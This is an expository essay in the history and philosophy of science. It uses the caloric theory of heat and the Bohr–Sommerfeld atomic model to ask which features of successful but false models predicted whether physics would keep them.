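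Laplace calculated the ratio of the specific heats of air from measurements by Delaroche and Bérard, who had cooled two equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees, one at atmospheric pressure and one at 1.36 times that pressure. The denser air gave off 1.24 times as much heat. Laplace assumed that air at a given pressure and volume contains a definite amount of heat, and that at constant pressure this amount is proportional to the volume. The ratio is then 0.36 divided by 0.24, which is 1.5.

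This calculation did rely on caloric, because it treated heat as something that air contains in a definite amount. It also relied on Delaroche and Bérard's result, which implied that a gram of air has a lower specific heat when compressed. Callendar notes that Regnault's experiments about forty years later showed this to be wrong. Air at 1.36 times the pressure has 1.36 times the mass, so it should give off about 1.36 times as much heat. If we put that figure into Laplace's calculation, the ratio becomes 0.36 divided by 0.36, or 1, and the correction disappears. In the 1820s Laplace derived a fuller law for the specific heat of air under pressure, and its agreement with the same faulty measurements seemed at the time to confirm the caloric theory again.

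### The gas laws from a fluid

In 1821 Laplace derived the gas laws from caloric. *Inventing Temperature* sets out the argument. Let ρ be the density of the gas and c the amount of free caloric in each molecule, meaning the caloric that can repel other caloric. The repulsion between two molecules is proportional to c². The pressure comes from one layer of gas repelling the next, so the density enters twice, once for each layer:

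P = K₁ρ²c²

Laplace took temperature to be the density of free caloric in the space between the molecules. This depends on how much caloric each molecule gives off, which he took to be proportional both to the caloric around it, ρc, and to its own supply, c:

T = K₂ρc²

K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

P = (K₁/K₂)ρT

Density is inversely proportional to volume, so this is the ideal gas law. The amount of caloric in a molecule, which nobody could measure, has cancelled out.

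### Carnot's engine

In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to study the maximum work a steam engine could produce. Kostic (2025), in *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'*, explains Carnot's analogy with a waterwheel. Water drives a wheel by falling to a lower level, without being used up. Carnot thought that caloric similarly drove an engine by falling from the temperature of the boiler to that of the condenser, and that none of it was used up.

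Carnot then imagined an engine with no friction, in which caloric never passes from hot to cold without doing work. Such an engine is reversible, meaning that the work it produces is enough to carry the same caloric back up to the boiler. Suppose that it produces 26 units of work when 100 units of caloric fall, and that someone builds a better engine that produces 30. The better engine could drive the reversible one backwards, which would return all the caloric to the boiler and leave 4 units of work produced from nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible. It follows that no engine can do better than a reversible one, whatever substance it uses, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

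That conclusion is still part of thermodynamics, but the premise about caloric is false. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, a reversible engine that takes in 100 units of heat turns 26 into work and passes on only 74 to the condenser. Engines of Carnot's time were less than 5% efficient, so, as Kostic points out, the heat going in and the heat coming out were equal within measurement error.

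The false premise also affects the proof. The better engine would pass only 70 units to the condenser, while the reversed engine would draw 74 from it. The 4 extra units of work would come from heat in the condenser, so energy would be conserved. To rule this out, Kelvin and Clausius needed a new principle, the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids a machine whose only effect is to turn heat completely into work. Callendar defends Carnot by arguing that his description of the cycle assumed only that a body that returns to its original state contains its original heat. That is a fair point about the cycle, but Carnot's contradiction does require caloric to be conserved.

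### Friction, weight and Joule

Caloric theorists had to explain why friction produces heat. Their usual answer was that it grinds latent caloric out of the material. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, tested this answer in *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798), using a machine for boring cannon. According to Callendar, Rumford used a blunt tool to bring 26.5 pounds of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours, producing only 4,145 grains of metal powder, about 0.6 of a pound. If the heat had come out of the powder, each gram would have had to release enough to bring about 45 grams of cold water to the boil. The supply of heat also seemed inexhaustible, which is hard to believe of a substance stored in a piece of metal.

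Rumford checked that the powder needed as much heat per degree as the solid metal. For a follower of Irvine, this should have been decisive, because in Irvine's theory the heat per degree determines the total caloric. A follower of Lavoisier could reply that the powder had lost combined caloric, which the check did not measure. Humphry Davy answered this objection a year later, when he reported melting two blocks of ice by rubbing them together. Water contains more heat than ice, so friction could not have produced the water by releasing heat from the ice.

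Attempts to weigh heat were less damaging to the theory. In *An inquiry concerning the weight ascribed to heat* (1799), Rumford reported that he could not detect any increase in weight when a body became hotter. Black admitted that this was a strong objection to a material fluid. Caloric theorists could answer it by supposing that the fluid was weightless or too light to weigh, but weighing could then no longer test the theory.

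The theory survived all this because, as Callendar explains, the idea that heat was motion was still too vague to replace it. Nobody knew how to measure the motion, or whether a given amount of it always produced the same amount of heat. James Joule answered both questions in the 1840s. Flamm quotes his 1847 conclusion that whenever energy of motion seems to vanish, heat appears, most often through friction. Joule also measured how much energy it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In modern units, warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, the energy that the same kilogram would gain by falling 427 metres.

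Heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate, so caloric cannot be conserved. Friction creates heat and engines use it up, and only the total energy stays the same. A caloric theorist could have given up conservation and said that friction generates the fluid, as Callendar says Cavendish and others maintained. But conservation was the reason for believing that latent heat was still in the water, and Carnot's comparison of a heat engine to a waterwheel depended on it too.

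### What survived

Philosophers still disagree about what this history shows. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theory were not at least roughly true. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false, including the caloric theory. If so many successful theories described things that don't exist, the success of our present theories is weak evidence that the things they describe exist. This argument is called the pessimistic induction.

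The speed of sound seems to be a good example for Laudan's argument. Laplace reduced the error in its predicted value from 16% to 2.5%, and he explained the result using caloric, a fluid that doesn't exist.

The philosopher Stathis Psillos answers that we should separate the parts of a theory that produced its successes from the parts that didn't. If physics still includes the parts that did, realists can give up the rest without embarrassment. The proof of Laplace's theorem supports him. It relies on the two specific heats and on the facts that compression warms air and that the heat has no time to escape. Physicists still accept all of these, and the proof doesn't assume that heat is a fluid.

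*Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (Chang 2002) argues against Psillos that beliefs about the material fluid were central to the theory's successes. It adds that a claim's survival in later science does not show that the claim is true. Laplace's value of 1.5 supports Chang, because Laplace obtained it by treating heat as something that air contains. That part of the success turned out to depend on bad data, so Psillos can reasonably say that it was never a real success, but nobody in 1816 could have known this. Physicists needed better measurements and a rival theory before they could tell which parts of Laplace's work to keep, and a realist about today's theories has to decide which parts to keep without that help. *A Critique of Localized Realism* also disputes Psillos's use of the caloric case.

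Some of the disagreement concerns what the caloric theorists believed. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that historians can settle it by judging how well each side reconstructs Black's and Lavoisier's statements about whether heat is material. Lavoisier's statements differ enough from one another that a short quotation can support either side.

Votsis and Schurz defend structural realism, the view that science can tell us how unobservable things are related but not what they are like in themselves. Their best example is thermal expansion. In the caloric theory, more caloric means stronger repulsion and therefore a larger volume. In the kinetic theory, which identifies heat with the motion of particles, more energy of motion means higher internal pressure and therefore a larger volume. The kinetic theory has no caloric, but the chain of relations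 is the same. Votsis and Schurz claim less about latent heat, only that both theories accept Black's regularity and attribute it to some unobserved cause.

The shared chain, though, is only that three quantities rise together, and many false theories could include the same claim. It isn't always true either, since water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. Votsis and Schurz test two of the five successes they list and are cautiously optimistic about the others, but one of these, the elasticity of gases, is much less favourable to them.

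Norton's proposal that realists treat caloric theory as an idealization also lets the word "caloric" refer to heat, as long as heat and work are not exchanged. If we mix a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C, both reach 50 °C, and the hot water has lost as much heat as the cold water has gained. Caloric theorists described this correctly, so it seems perverse to say they were talking about nothing. One objection is that a word changes its meaning when the theory around it changes. Norton replies that the word could refer to so few things that small differences between the theories do not matter.

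This works well for mixtures but not for the speed of sound. When a sound wave compresses air, the surrounding air does work on it, and this work raises its temperature without any release of hidden heat. Laplace believed that a third of the heat we supply to air at constant pressure becomes latent in the air. The modern figure is two-sevenths, but that energy leaves the air as work when the expanding air pushes back the atmosphere. Carnot's engine also lies outside Norton's limits, and there "caloric" could plausibly refer to entropy. In a reversible engine, the quantity that goes in and comes out unchanged is heat divided by absolute temperature, which Clausius later named entropy. In the example above, 100/423 and 74/313 are both about 0.236. Kostic is probably right that Carnot himself can't have meant entropy, but the word "caloric" still matches heat in a mixing experiment and entropy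 in an engine.

The word itself may have misled people. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, argues that whether scientists keep a term is partly an accident of how their language develops. Keeping a word can hide a radical change of theory, and dropping one can hide continuity. He asks what we would now say if physicists had kept "caloric". We might explain the speed of sound by saying that compression creates caloric, a claim Laplace would have rejected even though he used the word. Physicists did keep "latent heat", although they now think the heat that melts ice becomes potential energy as the ice's molecules pull away from one another. We therefore have to look at the claims physicists gave up, which would be false under any name: that heat is a separate substance, that it is conserved and that it repels itself.

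### One law, two ontologies

The gas laws are the clearest example of a successful law giving little evidence about what exists. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli derived Boyle's law from particles in motion in 1738, more than eighty years before Laplace's derivation from caloric. Flamm notes that textbooks still use essentially the same argument as Bernoulli.

Suppose that a particle of mass m moves back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits one of them v/2L times a second and delivers a push of 2mv each time, so its average force on that wall is mv²/L. In a real gas the particles move in all directions, and on average a third of their motion is along any one of them. The pressure is therefore

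P = ρv²/3

If temperature is proportional to v², pressure is proportional to ρT, as in Laplace's caloric theory. The kinetic and caloric theories give the same law, but they disagree about what happens inside the gas when we halve its volume at constant temperature.

| | Laplace's caloric | Particles in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Density | doubles | doubles |
| Each molecule | loses 29% of its free caloric | keeps the same average energy |
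| Cause of the pressure | repulsion between molecules | impacts on the wall |
| Pressure | doubles | doubles |

Structural realists can't easily explain this case. If each molecule keeps the same amount of the hidden quantity, doubling the density quadruples the pressure in Laplace's theory but only doubles it in Bernoulli's. The two theories relate the hidden quantity to pressure differently, so the relation that survived was between pressure, density and temperature, all of which we can measure. An accurate reconstruction of a neural network's activations gives similarly limited support to the dictionary used to produce it.

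Physicists needed results beyond the law that the two theories of gases shared to choose between them. William Whewell, in his history of the sciences, complained that Laplace's hypothesis had gained no such support. Laplace had to bring latent heat into his calculations, but the laws of latent heat did not confirm them, and the hypothesis did not seem to explain how the pressure of steam varies with temperature.

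The kinetic theory also had difficulties. The Dutch scientist Buys-Ballot objected that if molecules moved at hundreds of metres per second, gases would mix much faster than they do. Clausius replied in 1858 that a molecule travels only a short distance before it hits another and changes direction. Maxwell then used this distance to calculate the viscosity of a gas, its internal friction, and found that viscosity should not depend on density. This was surprising, because denser fluids are generally more viscous. A denser gas has more molecules to carry momentum from one layer to the next, but each travels a proportionately shorter distance between collisions, and the two effects cancel. Experiments confirmed the prediction, and this became a strong argument for the kinetic theory.

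## The Bohr orbit: accurate predictions from a false picture of the electron

Maxwell's prediction about viscosity was good evidence for molecules, which are real. The electron in a hydrogen atom does not travel round the nucleus along a definite path, but predictions just as surprising as Maxwell's, and far more precise, later persuaded physicists that it did. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed these orbits in 1913, the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld refined them over the next three years, and quantum mechanics replaced them about a decade later.

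### Bohr's assumptions and the hydrogen spectrum

Hydrogen in an electric discharge emits light at certain sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible lines in 1885, but nobody knew why it worked. Ernest Rutherford's work later showed that an atom has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus, and a hydrogen atom seemed to be one such nucleus with one electron circling it. But according to ordinary electrodynamics, the circling electron would radiate, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in far less than a billionth of a second, emitting a continuous range of frequencies on the way.

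Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, assumed that this does not happen. His theory of hydrogen comes down to these claims:

- The electron has certain permitted orbits, in which it obeys ordinary mechanics but does not radiate.
- It emits light only when it passes from one permitted orbit to another. The frequency ν of the light satisfies hν = energy lost, where h is Planck's constant.
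- In a permitted circular orbit, the angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) is a whole number n times h/2π.

The energies follow in a few lines. Let e be the size of the charge on both the electron and the nucleus, m the electron's mass, v its speed and r the radius of its orbit. In the units Bohr used, the nucleus attracts the electron with a force e²/r², and this force keeps the electron in its circle:

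mv²/r = e²/r²

The energy of motion is therefore e²/2r. The energy of attraction is −e²/r, so the total is −e²/2r. Combining the force equation with the condition mvr = nh/2π fixes the radius, and the radius fixes the energy:

r = n²h²/(4π²me²)

Eₙ = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²)

With modern values, the smallest orbit has a radius of 0.053 nanometres and an energy of −13.6 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.) The other orbits have energies of −13.6/n². When the electron drops from orbit n₂ to orbit n₁, the light has the frequency

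ν = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), where R = 2π²me⁴/h³

Setting n₁ to 2 gives Balmer's formula. R is the Rydberg constant, which spectroscopists had measured as 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr's values for e, m and h give 3.10 × 10¹⁵, about 6% too low, but those values were uncertain enough to account for the gap. Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, reports that theory and measurement agreed to within 1% by the end of the year.

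An electron that drops from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts. Light of that energy has a wavelength of 656 nanometres, and hydrogen has a bright red line at that wavelength.

Bohr even used the size of the orbits to explain why laboratory tubes had shown only 12 lines of Balmer's series, while the light of some stars and nebulae showed 33. The diameter of an orbit grows as n², so the 33rd orbit is about a thousand times as wide as the first. Bohr calculated that the gas would have to be extremely thin for atoms that large to fit between their neighbours.

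Physicists expected a charge to emit light at the frequency of its own motion, so they found it very hard to accept that the electron in Bohr's theory does not. When it drops from the second orbit to the first, it emits light of frequency 3R/4, although it revolves R/4 times a second in the outer orbit and 2R times a second in the inner one.

### Letting the nucleus move

Astronomers had seen a series of lines in the star ζ Puppis that looked like hydrogen's but needed half-integers in Balmer's formula. The British astrophysicist Alfred Fowler later produced them in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Such an atom is like hydrogen with twice the charge on the nucleus, which multiplies R by four. If n₁ is 4, the formula becomes

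ν = 4R(1/4² − 1/n₂²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n₂/2)²)

so every even n₂ gives almost exactly a hydrogen line, and every odd n₂ gives one of the supposed half-integers. Bohr predicted that the lines would also appear in helium without any hydrogen, and an experiment in Rutherford's laboratory confirmed this in September 1913.

Fowler then objected that the factor was not quite 4. AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr’s model*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, gives the measured ratio as about 4.0016. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, which would be right only if it were infinitely heavy. In fact the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of mass, and we can allow for this by replacing the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus has 1,836 times the mass of an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294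 times, so the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

Later measurements agree. In *A spectroscopic determination of e/m*, Houston obtained constants of 109,677.759 for hydrogen and 109,722.403 for helium, with the helium value already divided by 4. Four times the ratio of helium to hydrogen is again 4.00163.

Bohr did not adjust anything to get this number, since physicists knew the masses from other work. When Einstein heard about the helium result, he concluded that Bohr's theory must be right. The test also needed good data. AIP points out that the wavelengths published for ζ Puppis in 1897 would have given a ratio of 4.00101 or 4.00011, depending on the column of the table used.

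### Sommerfeld's ellipses

Under high resolution, hydrogen's red line appears as two lines close together. Physicists had known of this *fine structure* since 1887, but Bohr's formula predicted only one line.

Sommerfeld allowed the electron to move in ellipses as well as circles. He added a second quantum number, k, which fixes the shape of the orbit. It runs from 1 for the most elongated ellipse up to n for the circle. In Newtonian mechanics this changes nothing that we can observe, because all orbits with the same n have the same energy. Sommerfeld then applied special relativity. An electron in an elongated ellipse passes close to the nucleus at high speed, where its mass increases slightly, and the whole ellipse slowly turns. Orbits with the same n now differ a little in energy. For a nucleus with Z units of charge, the energy in electronvolts is very nearly

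E = −13.6 (Z²/n²) [1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, is the electron's speed in Bohr's smallest orbit as a fraction of the speed of light.

For the second level of hydrogen, n/k − 3/4 is 1.25 for the elliptical orbit and 0.25 for the circular one, so the level splits by 13.6/4 × α²/4, or about 0.000045 electronvolts. The table shows how each correction changes the calculated wavelength of the red line.

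| Red line of hydrogen | Wavelength in air, nanometres |
|---|---|
| Bohr, nucleus fixed | 655.93 |
| Bohr, nucleus moving | 656.29 |
| Sommerfeld, two brightest lines | 656.271 and 656.285 |
| Measured by Houston | 656.271 and 656.285 |

The overall scale of these figures depends on a modern value of R that physicists obtain partly from hydrogen, so the independent tests are the 0.36-nanometre shift caused by the motion of the nucleus and the 0.014-nanometre splitting.

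Sommerfeld knew about hydrogen's double line when he devised his theory, but he did not fit the theory to the size of the splitting. His formula also predicted the fine structure of ionised helium, where the splitting of each level is 2⁴ = 16 times as large and so easier to measure. Friedrich Paschen confirmed this prediction in 1916. Max Planck compared Sommerfeld's achievement with the prediction of Neptune, which suggests he expected the orbits to be as real as the planet.

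In 1928 Paul Dirac published a relativistic quantum equation for the electron. Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved it exactly for hydrogen that same year and got the energy levels given by Sommerfeld's formula. Dirac's theory has no orbits, and it gives the electron *spin*, a built-in angular momentum with no counterpart in Sommerfeld's theory of 1916. Physicists normally explain the fine structure as partly an effect of spin. Ralph Kronig, one of the first to think of electron spin, called the agreement between the two theories "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

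### Where the theory failed

Sommerfeld's formula gives energy levels, and each spectral line corresponds to a difference between two levels. The third level of hydrogen has three orbits and the second has two, so the red line could have up to six components. A further rule determines which of them appear. If the angular momentum quantum number k has to change by exactly one, there are three components, whereas quantum mechanics allows five.

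In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, Vickers reports that the historian Helge Kragh counted six versions of Sommerfeld's theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in these rules. None fitted the measurements perfectly, but most physicists were satisfied and blamed the discrepancies on stray electric fields or experimental error. This was reasonable at the time, because physicists could not eliminate stray fields, which do disturb the spectral lines.

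The model was less accurate for atoms with more than one electron. Bohr's 1913 paper spaced the electrons equally around a ring, which puts neutral helium's two electrons on opposite sides of the nucleus. The nucleus attracts each electron with a force of 2e²/r², and the other electron repels it with a force of e²/4r², so each moves as if it were alone with a nucleus of charge 1.75. Removing both electrons should then take 2 × 13.6 × 1.75² = 83.3 electronvolts. Removing the second takes 54.4 of these, which leaves 28.9 for the first. The measured value is 24.6, so the prediction is 18% too high, compared with an error of a few parts in 100,000 for hydrogen. Physicists tried other arrangements of the two orbits, but none gave the right answer.

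The theory also failed to explain much of the Zeeman effect, the splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field. Sommerfeld could explain the simplest pattern, in which one line becomes three, but sodium and many other elements show more complicated patterns. Schindler's *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* describes the attempts to explain this "anomalous" effect. In 1920 Sommerfeld added a fourth quantum number, but he could not say which property of the orbit it described and attributed it to a "hidden rotation". Alfred Landé then matched the data by allowing half-integer quantum numbers and supposing that the inner part of the atom rotated, but he had to count its contribution to the energy twice. Wolfgang Pauli showed that this led to absurd results and assigned the extra property to the outer electron. The property took two values, and Pauli thought no classical picture could describe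 it.

In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the electron spins on its axis, which explained the anomalous patterns. Their calculation of the fine structure was off by a factor of two until Llewellyn Thomas corrected its treatment of relativity. Even then, the surface of the spinning ball would have had to move faster than light. Physicists kept spin as a property of the electron but abandoned the picture of a rotating ball.

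According to Kragh, whom Luo and Chua cite, persistent disagreements of this kind were a major reason physicists abandoned the Bohr–Sommerfeld theory, even before Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation in 1926. They had refined the orbits for a decade without eliminating the errors outside the simplest atoms.

### What replaced the orbit

In quantum mechanics, an electron in a hydrogen atom has a state, which determines how likely we are to find it in each place, but it has no path. In Bohr's model, an electron in the lowest state circles the nucleus in a plane, at a distance of 0.053 nanometres and with an angular momentum of h/2π. In quantum mechanics, an electron in the lowest state has no orbital angular momentum, and we are equally likely to find it in any direction from the nucleus. Bohr's distance of 0.053 nanometres is still the one at which we are most likely to find it.

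Schrödinger's equation gives the same energies as Bohr's model, −13.6/n² eV, and the same correction for the motion of the nucleus. An electron that drops to a lower level still emits light of frequency ν, where hν is the energy it loses. Quantum mechanics also kept the whole numbers n and k, with the same ranges, but k no longer describes the shape of an ellipse. In Dirac's theory, it gives the electron's total angular momentum, including spin.

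Physicists also had to reinterpret some experiments after the theory changed. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, and it split in two. Physicists took this as confirmation that orbits can tilt only at certain angles. The outer electron of a silver atom turned out to have no orbital angular momentum, so the splitting comes from its spin.

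Ghins (2012), in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, notes that physics courses still present Bohr's model as an example of successful modelling. Luo and Chua add that physicists use the Bohr–Sommerfeld version as a first approximation, especially for the energy levels and lowest state of hydrogen, where they know how large its errors are. Physicists still calculate with the model but no longer believe that the electron follows an orbit.

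### McMullin's argument from fertility

Ernan McMullin, whose account of de-idealization appeared above, thought that the history of Bohr's model supported realism. His argument runs as follows:

1. A good model leaves things out for simplicity, and when its predictions go slightly wrong, the model itself suggests what to put back.
2. Physicists corrected Bohr's model in this way several times, and its predictions improved.
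3. Corrections of this kind succeed only if the original model idealizes the real structure of its target.
4. Bohr's model therefore idealized the real structure of the hydrogen atom.

McMullin called this capacity for successful correction *fertility* and thought it gave "perhaps the strongest grounds" for scientific realism. Fertility differs from predicting something new, because the correction usually comes after the discrepancy is found. It also differs from ad hoc repair, in which scientists add whatever fits the data. McMullin thought that anyone who takes seriously the idea of two bodies attracting each other must eventually allow for a moving nucleus, elliptical orbits and relativity.

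Schindler replies that the corrections did not come about in this way. Doubling the nuclear charge to get helium applies the model to another element but does not make it more realistic. McMullin says that the ordinary laws of motion require ellipses, but Bohr's electron already broke the ordinary laws by not radiating. Sommerfeld kept the circles and treated them as the most likely orbits, which is odd if he was removing a simplification. The motive for the ellipses was to fit the data. In 1914 W. E. Curtis had measured the hydrogen lines precisely enough to show that Balmer's formula was inexact. Bohr found that relativity with circular orbits explained only a third of the deviation, and only then suggested that the orbits might not be circular. McMullin accepted that spin was not part of the original model in any sense, but he still counted it towards the model's fertility.

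Bohr's paper gives McMullin more support than Schindler allows. In its first section, before any of the discrepancies came up, Bohr assumes "for simplicity" that the electron's mass is negligible beside that of the nucleus and that its speed is small compared with that of light. He also says that a single electron would in general move in an ellipse, but that assuming a circle makes no difference to the calculation. He and Sommerfeld later removed these three simplifications. They may have done so because of the data, but they could already tell from the model which assumptions to revise.

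If so, Schindler's account of the history does not refute the argument, and we have to question the argument's third premise. The corrections succeeded although the electron has no orbit. McMullin could answer that the model did idealize something real, a light negative charge bound to a heavy positive one. This is true, and it explains why allowing for the nucleus's motion worked. That correction depends on the nucleus's mass and doesn't require an orbit, since quantum mechanics includes the same correction without one. But then we can't use a model's fertility to tell which of its parts are real.

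The same problem affects controlled limits. As the ratio of the electron's mass to the nucleus's mass shrinks to zero, the corrected formula becomes Bohr's original one. Sommerfeld's fine structure disappears as α shrinks to zero. Both quantities are measurable, and physicists can calculate the error from ignoring them. But the model gives the electron an orbit with or without these corrections, so neither limit tests whether the orbit exists.

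Schindler also describes a true theory that lacked fertility. The kinetic theory of gases describes real molecules, but for several decades it needed an arbitrary repair, whereas Bohr's theory of imaginary orbits seemed to improve naturally. In kinetic theory, the ratio of a gas's two specific heats is (f + 2)/f, where f is the number of independent ways in which a molecule can move. A point particle has three, which gives 1.67, but the measured ratio for oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen is about 1.4. Their molecules consist of two atoms, so physicists added two ways of rotating and one of vibrating, and got 1.33. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann got the right answer, 1.40, by leaving out the vibration. James Clerk Maxwell objected that the spectra of these gases showed that their molecules do vibrate, and nothing in the theory explained why the vibration should not count. Quantum mechanics later showed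 that collisions at room temperature rarely have enough energy to start the vibration.

### Luck or shared structure

If the orbits do not exist, something else must explain why Sommerfeld got the right formula. Vickers has given two answers. Both concern selective realism, Psillos's view that the parts of a theory responsible for its successes are at least roughly true.

In 2012 Vickers thought that this view would have difficulty explaining Bohr's success and almost certainly could not explain Sommerfeld's. Its best hope with Bohr is a derivation of the Rydberg constant that Norton had reconstructed, which hardly mentions orbits. It starts from Balmer's formula as a measured fact, so that the energy levels are −hR/n² with R unknown. For very large n, a drop to the next level down gives light of frequency 2R/n³. An electron so far from the nucleus should behave almost classically, and a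 classical electron with energy −hR/n² revolves at a frequency whose square is 2h³R³/(π²me⁴n⁶). Setting this equal to the square of 2R/n³ gives

R = 2π²me⁴/h³

which is Bohr's result. The electron needs something like an orbit only when n is huge, and the approximation is good there. At n = 100 the frequencies of the light and of the revolution differ by 1.5%, and at n = 10,000 by 0.015%. For the lower levels, the derivation assumes only that the electron has states with definite energies, and quantum mechanics agrees.

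Vickers concluded that the success of Sommerfeld's theory was almost certainly not due to its truth. He reasoned that whatever Sommerfeld got right is also part of modern quantum mechanics. If those true assumptions were enough to produce the formula, a physicist today could derive it from them without mentioning spin. But spin is essential to the modern derivation, so Sommerfeld must have relied on something false.

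Many physicists had reached a similar view. They explained the luck by saying that Sommerfeld made two mistakes, using classical mechanics and ignoring spin, which cancel for hydrogen. In *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, Vickers contrasts this explanation with the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn's 1983 argument that the two theories share a deep mathematical structure.

In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge*, Vickers argues that Sommerfeld's theory succeeded because it shares structure with quantum mechanics. Without relativity, Sommerfeld required two quantities of the orbit to be whole-number multiples of h. A better approximation to quantum mechanics adds a half to each number. This correction doesn't spoil the result, because the energy depends only on the sum of the two numbers, and adding two halves gives another whole number. It should have spoiled the result if the original whole numbers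 were an error that another error cancelled. For the relativistic case, Vickers relies on Biedenharn's comparison. Sommerfeld removed the slow turning of the ellipse by describing it from a rotating point of view, and a matching step in the solution of Dirac's equation removes the spin. The turning orbit and the spin play the same part in the two theories, and neither Sommerfeld nor Dirac added it as a separate assumption, since each follows from making the theory relativistic.

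The case for cancelling errors is stronger once relativity is included, though, because the energy then depends on k separately as well as on the sum. Replacing the k values 1 and 2 for hydrogen's second level with 1/2 and 3/2 makes the splitting 8/3 of the measured one. Spin then adds or subtracts a half, which makes k a whole number again. The physicist Stefan Keppeler has shown this cancellation in detail. Vickers answers that Keppeler uses an approximation in which "spin" has a different meaning, and that no one can remove spin from Dirac's full theory to see what happens. The warning is fair, but it does not explain why Sommerfeld could leave out both half-unit corrections and still get the right answer.

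Vickers later held that the success of Sommerfeld's theory should have made physicists in 1916 much more confident in its mathematical structure but only somewhat more confident in the orbits. This is a form of structural realism about a single case, and it still implies that good evidence raised the credibility of orbits that do not exist.

### A fiction that explains

The philosopher Alisa Bokulich thinks we can use the orbits in explanations while accepting that they are unreal. *Explanatory Fictions* (Bokulich 2009) discusses semiclassical mechanics, a modern method that combines classical paths with quantum rules. Atoms in a strong magnetic field absorb light in a pattern of regularly spaced peaks, and physicists can calculate the spacing from the time a classical electron would take to leave the nucleus and return. No electron follows such a path, but the calculation shows how the peaks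 would move if the field were stronger or weaker.

On Bokulich's account, a model explains something if it correctly shows how that thing depends on the conditions, and if we can use a better theory to determine where to trust the model. Bohr's model meets this standard for the energies of hydrogen. It predicts, for example, that doubling the charge on the nucleus makes the levels four times as deep. Luo and Chua report that Bokulich also claims the model cannot be de-idealized into quantum mechanics, since no correction gradually turns an electron with a path into one without a path. The orbit differs in this way from the frictionless plane, where adding a little friction leaves the plane and the block in place.

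Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, agrees that Bokulich's view is broadly realist but denies that realists need a more moderate position to accommodate fictional models. For anyone using the model, this disagreement matters less than the limits that Bokulich's account requires. Bohr's model gives a good explanation of why hydrogen's red line is at 656 nanometres but the wrong angular momentum for the lowest state, and nothing in the model shows which result is reliable.

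## Which marks separated retained models from abandoned ones

Physicists learned where to trust Bohr's model by comparing it with quantum mechanics, which did not yet exist when they were deciding whether to believe in the orbits. To judge a model before its replacement arrives, we need a *mark*, a property that the models physicists retained had and the models they abandoned lacked. The histories of the frictionless plane, the ideal gas, caloric and the Bohr orbit suggest six candidates:

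- *Known falsehood*: people used the model's simplifying assumption knowing that it was false.
- *Controlled limit*: a measurable quantity shrinks to zero in the model, as friction does on the ideal plane.
- *Corrections from within*: the model suggests its own corrections, which is what McMullin called fertility.
- *Shrinking residuals*: a *residual* is what remains unexplained after a model has accounted for all it can. As physicists refine the model, its residuals get smaller, and this continues in new settings.
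- *Independent agreement*: methods that rely on different assumptions measure the things the model posits and give the same values.
- *Survival in the successor*: the *successor*, the theory that replaces or corrects the model, still contains the things the model posited and explains where the model worked.

| | Frictionless plane | Ideal gas | Caloric | Bohr orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | Yes | Only after two centuries of use | Mostly no | Bohr knew of the conflict with electrodynamics but believed in the orbit |
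| Controlled limit | Yes | Yes | For the conservation of heat, not for the fluid | For the nucleus's motion and relativity, not for the orbit |
| Corrections from within | Yes | Yes for pressure, no for specific heats | Some | Yes until about 1920 |
| Shrinking residuals | Yes | Yes for pressure; specific heats had to wait for quantum mechanics | For sound, not for friction | For hydrogen, not for neutral helium |
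| Independent agreement | Not needed, since planes and blocks are visible | Yes, from 1908 | No | Apparently, in 1922 |
| Survival in the successor | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only survival in the successor theory cleanly separates the retained models from the abandoned ones in the four cases. That is almost true by definition, since a posit that later physics still contains has been retained, so this mark describes the outcome and can't predict it. Whether the successor explains where the model worked doesn't separate the cases, because successors explain the successes of abandoned models too. Thermodynamics explains why caloric theory gives the right answer when we mix hot and cold water, and quantum mechanics explains why Bohr's energies are right.

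### What physicists could see at the time

Scientists can look for the other five marks while they are still deciding what to believe, but each can mislead them.

Galileo knew that no plane is frictionless. People had relied on Boyle's law for almost two centuries before Clausius pointed out in 1857 that it holds exactly only if a gas's molecules take up a negligible share of the space and barely attract one another. Bohr knew from the start that his orbits broke the accepted laws of electrodynamics. He correctly concluded that those laws fail inside the atom, but he was wrong to think that the electron still follows an orbit.

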